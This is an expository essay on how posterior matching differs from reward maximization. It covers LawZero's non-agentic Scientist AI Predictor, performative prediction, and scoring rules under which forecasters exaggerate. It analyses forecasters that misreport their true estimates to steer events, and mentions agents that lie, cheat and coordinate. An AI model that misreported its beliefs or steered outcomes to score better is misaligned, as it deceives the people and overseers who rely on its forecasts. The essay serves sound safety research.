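# Posterior matching and reward maximization: whether the training target depends on the consequences of the answers

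## What do a posterior and an optimal policy each depend on?

Bayesian inference and reinforcement learning are two mathematical accounts of learning. Bayesian inference uses data to revise the probabilities of hypotheses or statements, and the revised probabilities are called a posterior. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to find which actions lead to reward. Ideally, it produces an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that gets as much reward as possible. Engineers can train a neural network toward either one. A posterior depends on assumptions and on data already collected, whereas an optimal policy depends on how the world will react to the learner's actions. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his Montreal nonprofit LawZero base part of a safety case on this difference. They argue that a system trained toward a posterior has no incentive to distort its answers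 to bring about particular consequences.

### The posterior

Suppose a forecaster has recorded the weather in a town for ten days, three of them rainy, and wants the probability of rain on the eleventh. Besides the record, the forecaster needs a generative model, which is a probabilistic account of how the data came about, and a prior. A simple model is that the town has a fixed rain rate θ between 0 and 1, and each day is rainy with probability θ, regardless of the weather on other days. The prior is the probabilities of the different values of θ before anyone looks at the record. A uniform prior gives all values equal weight.

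The generative model assigns a probability to the recorded data under each hypothesis, and statisticians call this the likelihood. For a particular run of three rainy and seven dry days it is θ³(1 − θ)⁷. Bayes' rule combines likelihood and prior:

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D)

Here h is a hypothesis (a value of θ), D is the data, and P(h | D) is the posterior. The denominator P(D) is the sum of the numerator over all hypotheses, or the integral when they form a continuum, and it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. To forecast the eleventh day, the forecaster averages θ over the posterior. With a uniform prior, the average is (3 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 1/3, which is slightly above the raw frequency of 3/10 because the prior's mean is 1/2.

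The forecast probability of rain depends on the prior, the data and the generative model. A prior that favors dry climates, with density proportional to (1 − θ)⁸, changes it from 1/3 to 1/5. Under the original prior, one more rainy day in the record changes it from 1/3 to 5/13. A generative model in which rain comes in spells would make the order of the days matter. The calculation doesn't include how anyone uses the forecast, so the probability is 1/3 whether a farmer plans a harvest around it or nobody reads it.

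Hypotheses can be much richer than a single number. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), each hypothesis is a whole causal theory of the world, and its prior probability falls exponentially with the number of bits it takes to write down. Nobody can sum over all such theories, so a neural network has to approximate the result.

Training a network requires a score, and the usual one for probabilities is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Expected log loss is lowest when the forecast equals the true distribution, as long as the forecast does not alter the outcome. If the true probability of rain is 1/3, the expected log loss (in natural logarithms) is 0.637 for a forecast of 1/3, 0.693 for 1/2 and 0.838 for 1/10.

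A network trained with the same score can learn to approximate a posterior. A programmer could simulate millions of towns, drawing each town's rain rate from the uniform prior and generating eleven days of weather. The network sees the first ten days and forecasts the eleventh. Among simulated towns with three rainy days in the first ten, a third have rain on the eleventh, so forecasting 1/3 gives the lowest average loss for that input. This is a small case of posterior matching, which means training a model so that its outputs approach a specified posterior.

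### The optimal policy

Reinforcement learning starts from a different picture. In the textbook account of Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent interacts with an environment, meaning everything outside the agent. At each step t the agent is in a situation s and takes an action a. Its policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each situation. The environment responds with an observation o, from which the agent works out its next situation. A reward function R attaches a number to each action in each situation, and the value of a policy is the expected total:

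V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

The optimal policy is the π that maximizes V(π). Many treatments, including the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), also discount later rewards, which doesn't change the structure.

Everything that matters for the comparison sits inside the expectation sign. The expectation runs over possible courses of events, and leaving aside the agent's internal bookkeeping, the probability of each course is a product:

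π(a₀ | s₀) × p_env(o₁ | a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p_env(o₂ | a₁, o₁) × …

The learner determines the π factors, and the world determines the p_env factors, which give the probability of each observation after what the learner has done. Murphy notes that p_env is usually unknown, which is much of why the subject is hard. Since V(π) depends on p_env, the best policy generally does too.

A single choice shows the effect. One button pays a sure reward of 1. Another pays 2 with probability q and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 2q on average. A policy that presses the risky button with probability b has value

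(1 − b) × 1 + b × 2q = 1 + b(2q − 1).

The best b is 1 when q is above 0.5 and 0 when q is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, every policy does equally well. So if the machine's owner lowers q from 0.6 to 0.4, the optimal policy changes from always gambling to never gambling. The posterior for rain stays at 1/3, because the owner hasn't changed the weather record, the prior, or the generative model.

The climate could also shift, and a gambler who has not heard about the new odds will keep gambling, so the comparison may look unfair. If nobody records the shift, the posterior stays at 1/3 and is a bad forecast, but a record of it would be new data and would change the posterior. A gambler who does not know q is in much the same position. Suppose the risky button has paid out three times in ten tries. With a uniform prior, the probability of a payout is again 1/3, so the gamble is worth 2/3 and the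 sure reward is better. The best choice given the gambler's beliefs therefore also depends on a prior and a record.

The optimal policy also depends on what each action would lead to and on a reward function that ranks the results. If the prize rises from 2 to 4 and the record stays the same, the gamble is worth 4/3 and the best choice changes. The probability of a payout, which can be calculated without ranking the results, is still 1/3.

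A posterior can also be about the future. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of asking whether it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and getting the answer 0.05. The question can also be about the effects of an action, such as the probability of a payout if someone presses the risky button. Researchers write such a question with do(press), which means that the press is set from outside and isn't treated as evidence. The answer describes a consequence, and pressing the button because of that answer is a further step that needs a reward to motivate it.

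### The Scientist AI proposal

Scientist AI, the design that Bengio's organization LawZero is developing, turns this difference into a safety claim. As Bengio and colleagues described it in 2025, the design pairs a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses the weighted theories to assign probabilities to answers. They argue that a reward-maximizing agent trained by reinforcement learning alters the world to increase its reward, while their model alters only its own parameters to fit a static dataset under a fixed prior. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal argument about one component, the Predictor. It requires a training objective that is zero at the posterior and positive everywhere else. It also requires consequence-invariance, a symmetry condition meant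 to keep the effects of the Predictor's answers out of its training. The Predictor may forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, but training may not select it for those consequences. An outside paper on safety engineering, *AI Safety* (2026), describes the result as separating prediction from outcome-seeking agency.

### What "non-agentic" can describe

LawZero's researchers call the Predictor non-agentic, which here means that it does not select its outputs for their effects. Their own account of agency is broader. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues divided agency into affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. They define a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. Scientist AI is meant to have high intelligence, few affordances and no goals.

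Their example of a preference shows that a target can be biased without depending on consequences. A classifier trained with ordinary log loss has no preference, they write, but one that puts double weight on one class does. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) repeats the point. In the rain example, doubling the weight on rainy days would move the best forecast from 1/3 to 1/2. This biased target still depends only on the prior, the model, the record and the weights, and not on what happens after the forecast goes out.

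*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a different test. Roughly, a system counts as an agent if it would change its policy once its actions began to have different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse on ice can go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right finds the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%. If the probability that the cheese is on the right changes to 0.1 and the mouse learns of the change, a mouse that wants cheese will switch to going left. This is the same idea as the q example, used here to detect agents.

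Writers use "agentic" and "non-agentic" to describe at least four things: the target of training, the training process, the trained model and the deployed system. Whichever test of agency one prefers, a good argument about one of these may have little bearing on the others.

In their case for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues (2026) take the posterior as their standard of honesty because the prior, the data and the class of models determine every answer, with no separate policy for what to report. An optimal policy, by contrast, depends by definition on the effects of the answers. The posterior may still be mistaken, as they acknowledge, if the data are thin or the models are wrong.

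The training process is whatever moves a network toward its target, including the choice of which version to keep. A company might train ten forecasters on the same weather record, release them all, and keep the one whose customers made the most money. Each forecaster's target was the posterior, but the company chose among them by results. The 2026 requirements therefore cover the objective, the update rule, and the choice among saved versions. Kenton and colleagues count the reinforcement learning process as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment.

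The trained model only approximates the target. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, a randomly initialized network has no coherent goals and neither does the ideal end point, so the difficulty is ensuring that the network does not acquire any during training. The 2026 paper therefore bounds, under stated assumptions, the probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor. This claim is weaker than the one about the target and needs more premises.

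Whether a model trained with reinforcement learning counts as goal-seeking, or as an agent, depends on the test. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a September 2026 post, Bengio observes that after training such a system behaves as if rewards were still coming, and he calls it goal-seeking. Kenton and colleagues hold that the frozen policy is generally not an agent, because it will not adapt when its actions start to have different effects. They compare it to a thermostat that keeps switching the heater in the same way after someone has rewired the heater to cool the room. A language model is harder to classify because, if it reads in its prompt that the odds have changed and makes a different choice, it has adapted even though its weights are frozen.

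Finally, the deployed system includes both the model and the software around it, which LawZero calls the Scaffold and which can withhold answers. In one of LawZero's examples, the Predictor estimates a 55% chance that a recipe produces a deadly toxin, then a 30% chance that releasing this figure leads to harm, so the Scaffold returns no prediction. Such software can also supply goals. Bengio told the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours that one can produce a policy from an honest predictor by asking it how likely each action is to achieve a goal. The 2026 paper acknowledges that the whole system may be agentic even if the Predictor is not, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) excludes the safety of agentic systems built on the Predictor from the argument.

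In the two-button example, suppose a predictor estimates q, the probability of a payout, and a few lines of code press the risky button whenever the estimate exceeds 0.5. If the predictor is told that q has dropped from 0.6 to 0.4, the code switches to the sure reward. The predictor only estimates a probability, but the predictor and the code together are an agent by Kenton and colleagues' test.

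## Does it matter that a learner's own choices produce its data?

Textbooks often explain the difference between prediction and reinforcement learning by where the data come from. In supervised learning, the usual way to train a predictor, a learner receives inputs with their correct outputs and must predict the outputs for new ones. In *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, Barto and Dietterich assume that these inputs come from a fixed probability distribution, D(x). They point out that reinforcement learning has no such distribution because the learner picks the inputs. A Tel Aviv University lecture slide, *Contrast with Supervised Learning*, gives only this difference.

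Barto and Dietterich illustrate a second difference with someone walking around with a mobile phone in search of better reception. Each reading shows how good one spot is, but not where to go next. The walker is trying to find the best spot, not to predict the signal everywhere, so a map of signal strength that is wrong almost everywhere would be good enough if its peak were in the right place.

The two fields differ in the source of the data and in the learner's goal, but many methods mix the two. A learner can produce its own data while aiming at a fixed target, or aim for the best results while working from a fixed record. The goal mostly determines whether the optimum depends on consequences, though the source of the data also matters, most obviously for accuracy.

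### Errors that compound

Suppose a program learns to drive by copying a person, using a record of the car's positions on the road and the steering at each one. A good driver never puts two wheels on the verge, so the record has no examples of what to do there. If the program makes a small error and the car ends up on the verge, it hasn't learned how to get back on the road. Barto and Dietterich observe that a program can be right 99.99% of the time in the positions a good driver visits and still crash this way.

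Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the probability of a mistake in the situations the expert meets, and T the number of steps. If the expert's choices determined the situations, the program would make Tε mistakes on average. When its own choices determine them, it can average as many as T²ε. The chance of a mistake in T steps is roughly Tε, and after one mistake the program may get everything wrong for up to T more steps. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is an average of 0.1 mistakes in the expert's situations and up to 10 in its own.

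Real problems can come close to this bound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which a learner trains with the correct previous output as input but later has to use its own. Their formula gives about 4.7 mistakes for the same ε and T. The same mismatch arises when a language model learns from human text and then continues its own.

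Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), trains the learner on the situations it causes. The program drives, and the expert labels each position it reached with the steering the expert would have chosen. The program then adds these examples to the earlier ones, retrains on all of them, and repeats the cycle. Under the paper's assumptions, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the resulting policies makes mistakes in proportion to T instead of T².

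Language-model developers do something similar in on-policy distillation. A small model writes text, a larger model supplies its probabilities for the next word at each point, and the small model learns to match them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines on-policy methods as those that evaluate and improve the policy that generates the data, and off-policy methods as those that learn about one policy from data that another produced. These terms describe where the data comes from but don't specify the learner's objective.

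In DAgger, the car moves as the learner steers, so the learner's driving determines which positions enter the dataset. The correct answer at each position is still whatever the expert would do. However, Ross and colleagues state their aim as a low loss on the situations that the learner itself visits, and a learner could achieve that by pulling over and staying parked, if the expert's steering is easy to match in a parked car. DAgger doesn't reward this, because each round fits the positions already collected. The loss can fall because the learner's answers improve or because the positions it visits get easier, and calculus can separate the two effects.

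### The two terms of the gradient

Write θ for the adjustable parameters of a model, z for a piece of data, and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss of the model on that data. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, study cases where the distribution of z also depends on θ. One of their examples is a bank that judges borrowers by their number of open credit lines, so that customers open more of them. Calling the distribution D(θ), the average loss is

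L(θ) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ).

If D(θ) has probability density p(z; θ), this average is the integral of ℓ(z; θ) × p(z; θ) over all z. The parameters appear in both factors, so the product rule gives two terms. The second contains the gradient of p, which equals p times the gradient of log p, and that turns it back into an average over the data:

∇L(θ) = E[ ∇ℓ(z; θ) ] + E[ ℓ(z; θ) × ∇log p(z; θ) ]

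The first part, the prediction term, gives the change in the model's answers that would lower the loss with the data held fixed. A gradient descent step along the second part, the shift term, moves probability from high-loss data to low-loss data.

In supervised learning on a fixed dataset, p does not depend on θ, so the shift term is zero. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the prediction term is zero instead. Let z be a full trajectory and let the loss be the negative total reward. The reward of a given trajectory does not depend on the policy's parameters, so the only way to improve the average is to make better trajectories more likely.

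The learner doesn't need a model of the environment to do this. Taking the logarithm turns the previous section's product of policy and environment factors into a sum, and the environment factors drop out of the gradient because they don't contain θ. The learner needs only its own action probabilities and the rewards it received, but training still depends on the environment through those rewards. In the two-button example, let b be the probability of pressing the risky button. The slope of the policy's value with respect to b is 2q − 1, so training raises b when q = 0.6 (a slope of 0.2) and lowers it when q = 0.4 (a slope of −0.2).

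When a prediction affects what it predicts, both terms can be nonzero. Izzo and colleagues give a toy case with a single parameter θ between −1 and 1. The loss is z × θ, where z comes from a normal distribution whose mean is a constant plus a multiple of θ. If that mean is θ + 0.5, the average loss is θ² + 0.5θ, the prediction term is θ + 0.5 and the shift term is θ. A learner that follows both terms settles at θ = −0.25, where the average loss is −0.0625, the lowest possible. A learner that follows only the prediction term settles at θ = −0.5, where the average loss is 0. It stays there because z averages zero at that point, so no other θ would do better on the same data. Moving to −0.25 would lower the loss only by changing the data, and the prediction term leaves out that effect.

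In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) identify the prediction term with an ordinary supervised loss. A learner that trains on this term alone, with fresh data after each update, can find only a stable point, where the model is the best one for the data it brings about. The learner needs the full gradient to reach the true optimum. They also note that the setup is a special case of reinforcement learning, in which the action is choosing which model to deploy and D(θ) is the response.

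So a learner can keep changing its own data and never receive a signal for changing them favorably. The result of training still depends on how the world responds. In the toy case, if the data reacted twice as strongly, with a mean of 2θ + 0.5, the learner that follows only the prediction term would settle at −0.25 instead of −0.5, even though nothing in training selects that point for its results. A fixed dataset rules out this weaker dependence as well.

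The shift term seldom enters prediction training by accident, because someone has to estimate how the data respond to changes in θ. Izzo and colleagues first make several updates using only the prediction term, record how the data change with θ, and estimate the response from those changes. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) similarly assumes that the optimizer knows the loss and the general form of the distribution but has to estimate how the distribution depends on θ. Data from a single deployed model may not be enough for this estimate. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that if a model always gives the same prediction for the same input, its data provide no comparison with the effects of a different prediction.

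Choosing among models by their results can have the same effect without any calculus. The company that kept the most profitable of its ten forecasters was in effect comparing ten values of θ by their consequences, even though each forecaster had trained only on the prediction term.

### Is reinforcement learning just supervised learning on better data?

Some researchers, including Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020) in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, play down the contrast between reinforcement learning and supervised learning. The code for a basic policy-gradient method looks much like supervised learning. *Extra Material*, part of an OpenAI tutorial, builds a "loss" from the log-probabilities of the actions taken, each weighted by the total reward of its episode. Without the weights, this would be ordinary log loss on a record of actions.

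The tutorial warns against reading the loss that way, because the data have to come from the current policy and the loss does not measure performance. If a programmer keeps minimizing it on the same batch after the first update, it can go to minus infinity while the policy gets worse.

Suppose a policy presses each of the two buttons half the time, with q = 0.6. Someone weights every press by its winnings and trains a new policy to imitate the weighted record. A risky press has an average weight of 1.2 and a safe press has a weight of 1, so the new policy presses the risky button with probability 0.545. If each new policy produces the data for the next round, that probability reaches about 0.86 after ten rounds. With q = 0.4, it falls to about 0.10. Each round is supervised learning on a fixed, weighted dataset, but the policy still comes to depend on the machine's odds because the odds determine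 the weights.

"Supervised learning on optimized data" is therefore a fair description, but the whole issue here is what "optimized" involves. Barto and Dietterich note that a supervised learning problem can always be turned into a reinforcement learning problem by treating the loss as a negative reward. They find no general way to do the reverse, because a reward scores the action taken without identifying the correct one. They also allow that modern formulations blur the boundary, and in practice examining particular methods is more useful than arguing over the two labels.

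### Four cases

The table compares four kinds of training. Variational inference approximates a posterior by adjusting a simpler distribution until the two are close. Offline reinforcement learning looks for a good policy using only an existing record of actions and results. Planning computes a good policy from a model of the environment.

| Kind of training | Does the learner make its own data? | Does the world respond during training? | Does the optimum depend on how the world responds? |
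|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning on a fixed dataset | No | No | No |
| Variational inference with samples from its own model | Yes | No | No |
| Offline reinforcement learning, or planning from fixed data | No, or only in simulation | No | Yes, on the response as the record or model represents it |
| Online reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Supervised learning and online reinforcement learning fit the textbook contrast, which is probably why it seems so natural, but the middle two rows of the table don't fit it.

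Take variational inference first. Suppose that the town with three rainy days in ten is either dry, with a rain rate of 0.2, or wet, with a rate of 0.5, and that both are equally likely beforehand. Bayes' rule gives a posterior probability of 0.63 that it is dry. Two hypotheses hardly call for an approximation, but they show how one works. The learner keeps a number w, its current probability for "dry", and draws guesses from it. It scores each guess h by

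log q(h) − log P(h, D)

where q(h) is the learner's own probability for the guess, so w for "dry" and 1 − w for "wet". P(h, D) is the prior probability of the hypothesis multiplied by the likelihood of the record. The learner then changes w to lower the average score.

The learner makes all of its own samples. Most are "dry" at w = 0.9 and "wet" at w = 0.1. From either start, with enough samples and sensible steps, w ends at 0.63, because the average score is lowest exactly when q equals the posterior. Training takes no new data from the real town. The town's weather record was complete before training began, and nobody checks what happens to the harvest after each guess.

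The gradient in variational inference has the same form as in reinforcement learning. The prediction term averages to zero, because raising one of the learner's probabilities means lowering others by the same total amount, so the average gradient comes entirely from the shift term. Telling the two methods apart therefore requires knowing where the scores come from, as well as which term a method follows. Variational inference scores a guess using the prior and the record, whereas a gambler's score is whatever the machine pays.

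Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) show in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* that the same algebra can serve both posterior matching and reward maximization. They write the reward into the model as a likelihood, then apply variational inference to sequences of actions. The resulting gradient closely resembles the usual policy gradient, with an extra term that encourages varied actions. Their target depends on reward because they put reward into the model, and sampling from the learner's own distribution would not have created that dependence.

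Practical variational inference often uses a family of distributions too simple to match the posterior. The learner then picks the member closest to the posterior by a particular measure of distance, and its answer can be quite wrong. The error depends on the family and the measure, not on how the answer is used.

A learner can therefore generate its own samples without its target depending on consequences. In offline reinforcement learning, the target depends on consequences even though the learner doesn't generate the data. The analyst has a fixed log and cannot change which actions people took, but still wants a decision rule with high value. Rawat calls this the clearest boundary case between economists' traditional work of inference and the engineer's work of control.

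The gambler's record of three payouts in ten presses is such a log. The analyst can work out the best policy from it without pressing a button. The data are fixed and the learner's outputs haven't affected anything yet, but which policy is best depends entirely on what the analyst expects each button to do.

Estimating a new policy's effects from a log also requires assumptions that a forecast may not need. Rawat lists two. Each recorded outcome must be the one that the recorded action would produce, and the log must include whatever influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. Suppose the person who made the log pressed the risky button only when a technician had just reset the machine, and the resets changed the odds. If the log omits the resets, three in ten may be a poor estimate of the odds on other days. A policy computed from the log would still be optimal for the modelled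 consequences, but it might lose money on the real machine.

### Realized and modelled consequences

Consequences can be realized or modelled. Realized consequences are the events that follow a learner's output and that the training process observes and uses. Modelled consequences are the events a model predicts would follow an action, whether or not anyone has tried it.

Online reinforcement learning learns from the consequences that actually occur. If the owner lowers q without telling anyone, an online learner starts to win less and eventually changes its policy. A planner that works from an old log will not respond to the change, but someone can change its policy by editing its model, without touching the machine. Many systems combine the two approaches. Barto and Dietterich describe methods that use supervised learning to estimate how the environment responds to each action, and then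 compute the policy that does best in the estimated environment. They also discuss learning in a simulator, which can be faster, safer and cheaper than learning on real equipment such as a robot aircraft.

Simulation can reproduce the shift term too. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that if the people deploying a model know the data's response well enough to simulate it, they can train a nearly optimal model without interacting with the real world. They also describe a method for cases where a prediction affects only the outcome it is about. The method uses records of past predictions and results to estimate how likely each outcome is after each possible prediction, then selects the prediction with the lowest expected loss, counting the prediction's own effect. All the learning happens on recorded data, but the final answer is chosen by its consequences and may differ from the forecast that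 would still be correct after publication.

A system trained on a fixed dataset, with no contact with the world, can still be optimizing for effects if its objective ranks the effects it predicts. Cutting off contact removes actual consequences from training but leaves predicted ones available. This matters for the safety argument because a lack of contact is not enough to rule out optimization for effects.

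For Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues want the training objective and updates to depend only on the fixed dataset and the prior, with no "on-policy feedback loop" from the model's deployed outputs. They also forbid any training signal that favors a Predictor for its "realized or desired" consequences. The ban on feedback alone would allow a planner that works from an old log. The second condition excludes that planner because its objective prefers some predicted results to others, which makes them "desired" consequences.

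The Predictor may still estimate modelled consequences, such as how likely a borrower is to default if the bank publishes a high risk score or a low one. A problem would arise if training then favored whichever score led to fewer defaults or made the Predictor look more accurate.

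## What happens when a forecast changes the event it forecasts?

If a bank gives a borrower a high risk score, it may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. Forecasts are usually scored with strictly proper scoring rules such as log loss and squared error, under which only the true probabilities get the best expected score. This guarantee assumes that the report does not affect the outcome, so it can fail for performative predictions.

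### One event and four forecasts

A concert hall puts on similar concerts all year. Before anyone published forecasts, 30% of the concerts sold out. A newspaper now prints a probability p that the next concert will sell out, and fans who see a high figure hurry to buy tickets, so the chance of a sellout becomes 0.3 + 0.5p. If the newspaper prints nothing, the chance stays at 0.3.

With a long record, the posterior for a sell-out is about 0.3, which is correct as long as nobody reads it. Once the newspaper prints it, the chance rises to 0.45. An analyst who retrains on that season's results will print 0.45, which raises the chance to 0.525, and printing 0.525 raises it to 0.5625. Each round halves the distance to 0.6, where the forecasts settle because printing 0.6 makes the chance 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. A forecast that is still correct after its publication has affected the event is called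 a fixed point.

The newspaper could also pick the forecast with the best expected score, counting the effect of printing it. This is the performatively optimal forecast. The expected log score is

(0.3 + 0.5p) × log p + (0.7 − 0.5p) × log(1 − p)

and it is highest at about p = 0.82. The true chance is then only about 0.71. Under the quadratic score, which is squared error with the sign reversed, the result is more extreme. The expected squared error simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1p, so the best report is 1. The newspaper would announce a certain sell-out when one concert in five still has empty seats.

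| How the newspaper chooses | Printed forecast | Chance afterwards | Expected log loss | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior from the old record | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.738 | 0.270 |
| Fixed point | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.240 |
| Best expected log score | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.638 | 0.218 |
| Best expected quadratic score | 1.00 | 0.80 | infinite | 0.200 |

A forecaster may print 0.82 even when it has correctly estimated the chance as 0.71, because printing 0.71 would lower the chance to about 0.66 and raise the log loss to 0.651.

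### Where the exaggeration comes from

The prediction term and shift term from the previous section both appear here. Write f(p) for the chance after the newspaper prints p, and f′(p) for its slope. The slope of the expected log score is

(f(p) − p) / (p(1 − p)) + f′(p) × log( p / (1 − p) )

The prediction term, on the left, is positive when the forecast is too low, negative when it is too high and zero at a fixed point. The shift term multiplies the forecast's influence on the event, here 0.5, by the difference between the forecaster's score if the concert sells out and its score if it doesn't. At the fixed point, 0.6, those scores are −0.51 and −0.92. The difference is 0.41, so the shift term is 0.20. The prediction term is zero there, so the forecaster gains by raising its forecast. At 0.82 the prediction term has fallen to −0.77 and cancels a shift term of 0.77.

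A forecaster that has said 0.6 therefore gets a better score if the event sells out. With a forecast below 0.5, it gets a better score if the event doesn't sell out. If the chance were 0.2 + 0.5p, the fixed point would be 0.4, but the best report under the log score would be about 0.18, with a true chance of 0.29. In both cases the score favors a forecast that makes the event easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, use "learning" for fitting current conditions better and "steering" for moving to more favorable conditions. Raising the forecast from 0.6 to 0.82 makes the fit worse, and would add 0.14 to the log loss if the chance of the event stayed at 0.6. But it also raises that chance to 0.71, which reduces the loss by 0.17.

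### Stable models and optimal models

The framework of Perdomo and colleagues covers whole models as well as single forecasts. They call the average loss L(θ) from the previous section the performative risk, and they call the model that minimizes it performatively optimal. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces leaves it unchanged, which makes it a stable point in the earlier sense. For a single probability under a strictly proper score, a stable forecast is the same as a fixed point.

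One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of their constants, the chance of heads is 0.6 plus a quarter of the amount by which the forecast exceeds one half. The stable forecast is 0.633, but the optimal forecast under squared error is 0.7, which makes the true chance 0.65. The optimal forecast is therefore off by five percentage points, even though the forecast has half as much influence as in the concert example.

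Their main theorem gives conditions under which repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. It uses three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- γ, the strong convexity, is a minimum curvature of the loss. High curvature keeps the best model from moving far when the data change a little.
- β, the smoothness, limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change with the data or the parameters.

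Retraining converges if ε < γ/β, and each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the concert example with squared error, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so this bound is 0.5, which matches the halving above.

If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention traffic forecasts, which can turn out wrong because drivers crowd onto a road forecast to be clear. In an extreme case, the chance that a road stays clear is 1 − p when the forecast is p. Starting from 0.3, retraining gives 0.7, then 0.3, then 0.7 again, and never reaches the fixed point at 0.5. Here ε equals γ/β.

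Perdomo and colleagues also bound the distance between stable and optimal models by 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. In the concert example with squared error, the bound is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.4. When influence is weak, retraining gets close to the optimum, which they present as good news for anyone who wants a low loss. A forecaster that maximizes its score also can't end up far from the fixed point in that case, which is mildly good news for anyone who wants honest forecasts.

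Most of this field treats the optimum as the goal. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that stable models can have a much higher performative risk than the best available model, and give conditions under which an algorithm can minimize that risk directly. That makes sense for a company that wants a small loss and does not mind how it gets it. But the extra reduction in loss comes from steering the outcome, which a non-agentic predictor is not supposed to do.

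The evidence is nearly all mathematical. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no one who has recorded how real data respond to a range of deployed models. Most experiments add an invented response to a real dataset. The theory shows what follows from a given response, but researchers have rarely measured how strong responses are in practice.

### When fixed points are missing, multiple or hard to find

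In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would necessarily invalidate itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount the reply that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave in 1954. If the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, at least one forecast comes true after publication. On a graph of the event's chance against the forecast, a continuous curve from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal.

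When people act on a forecast only if it crosses a threshold, the outcome is not a continuous function of the forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. A forecast of 90% triggers the care and turns out too high, while a forecast of 20% doesn't trigger it and turns out too low. Retraining alternates between the two, and no forecast is correct. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%, the highest that doesn't trigger extra care, so the patient's risk stays at 90%.

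Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can get around the missing fixed point by randomizing. However the event responds to the forecast, an efficient algorithm can find forecasts that are calibrated, meaning roughly that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. But calibrated forecasts can be nearly useless. In Perdomo's example, a forecast of p makes the event's chance p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. A forecaster that alternates at random between 0.5 and slightly above 0.5 is right on average, but its expected squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible for this event. Always forecasting 0, or always forecasting 1, would give an error of 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should steer events as well as be accurate. Someone worried about AI systems that steer events could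 accept the mathematics and draw the opposite conclusion, since the low error comes from making the event almost certain to happen or almost certain not to.

Two papers from 2026 continue this work. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* notes that jumps like the one in the intensive care unit are common wherever people act on a threshold. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* gives a method that finds stable random mixtures of models without assuming continuity. The method needs exponentially fewer deployments than earlier methods that also avoided that assumption.

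Strong influence makes stable models hard to find even when they exist. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) relate this difficulty to the ratio εβ/γ, which rises with the strength of the influence. Retraining converges quickly when the ratio is well below 1. When it is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known efficient algorithm, even with squared error and a linear response. This hardness result applies to models with many parameters; if the forecast is a single probability and the response is continuous, a simple search can find a stable value. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) finds that the strength of the feedback also determines whether a stable system can give valid ranges of uncertainty.

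There may also be several fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. In their example, customers respond to the forecast in such a way that 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 each match the probability that results from publishing them. Retraining ends at 0.1 if it starts a little below 0.6, and at 0.9 if it starts a little above. Both forecasts are honest, but the bank is much more likely to face a run with the forecast of 0.9.

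### Can a better scoring rule fix this?

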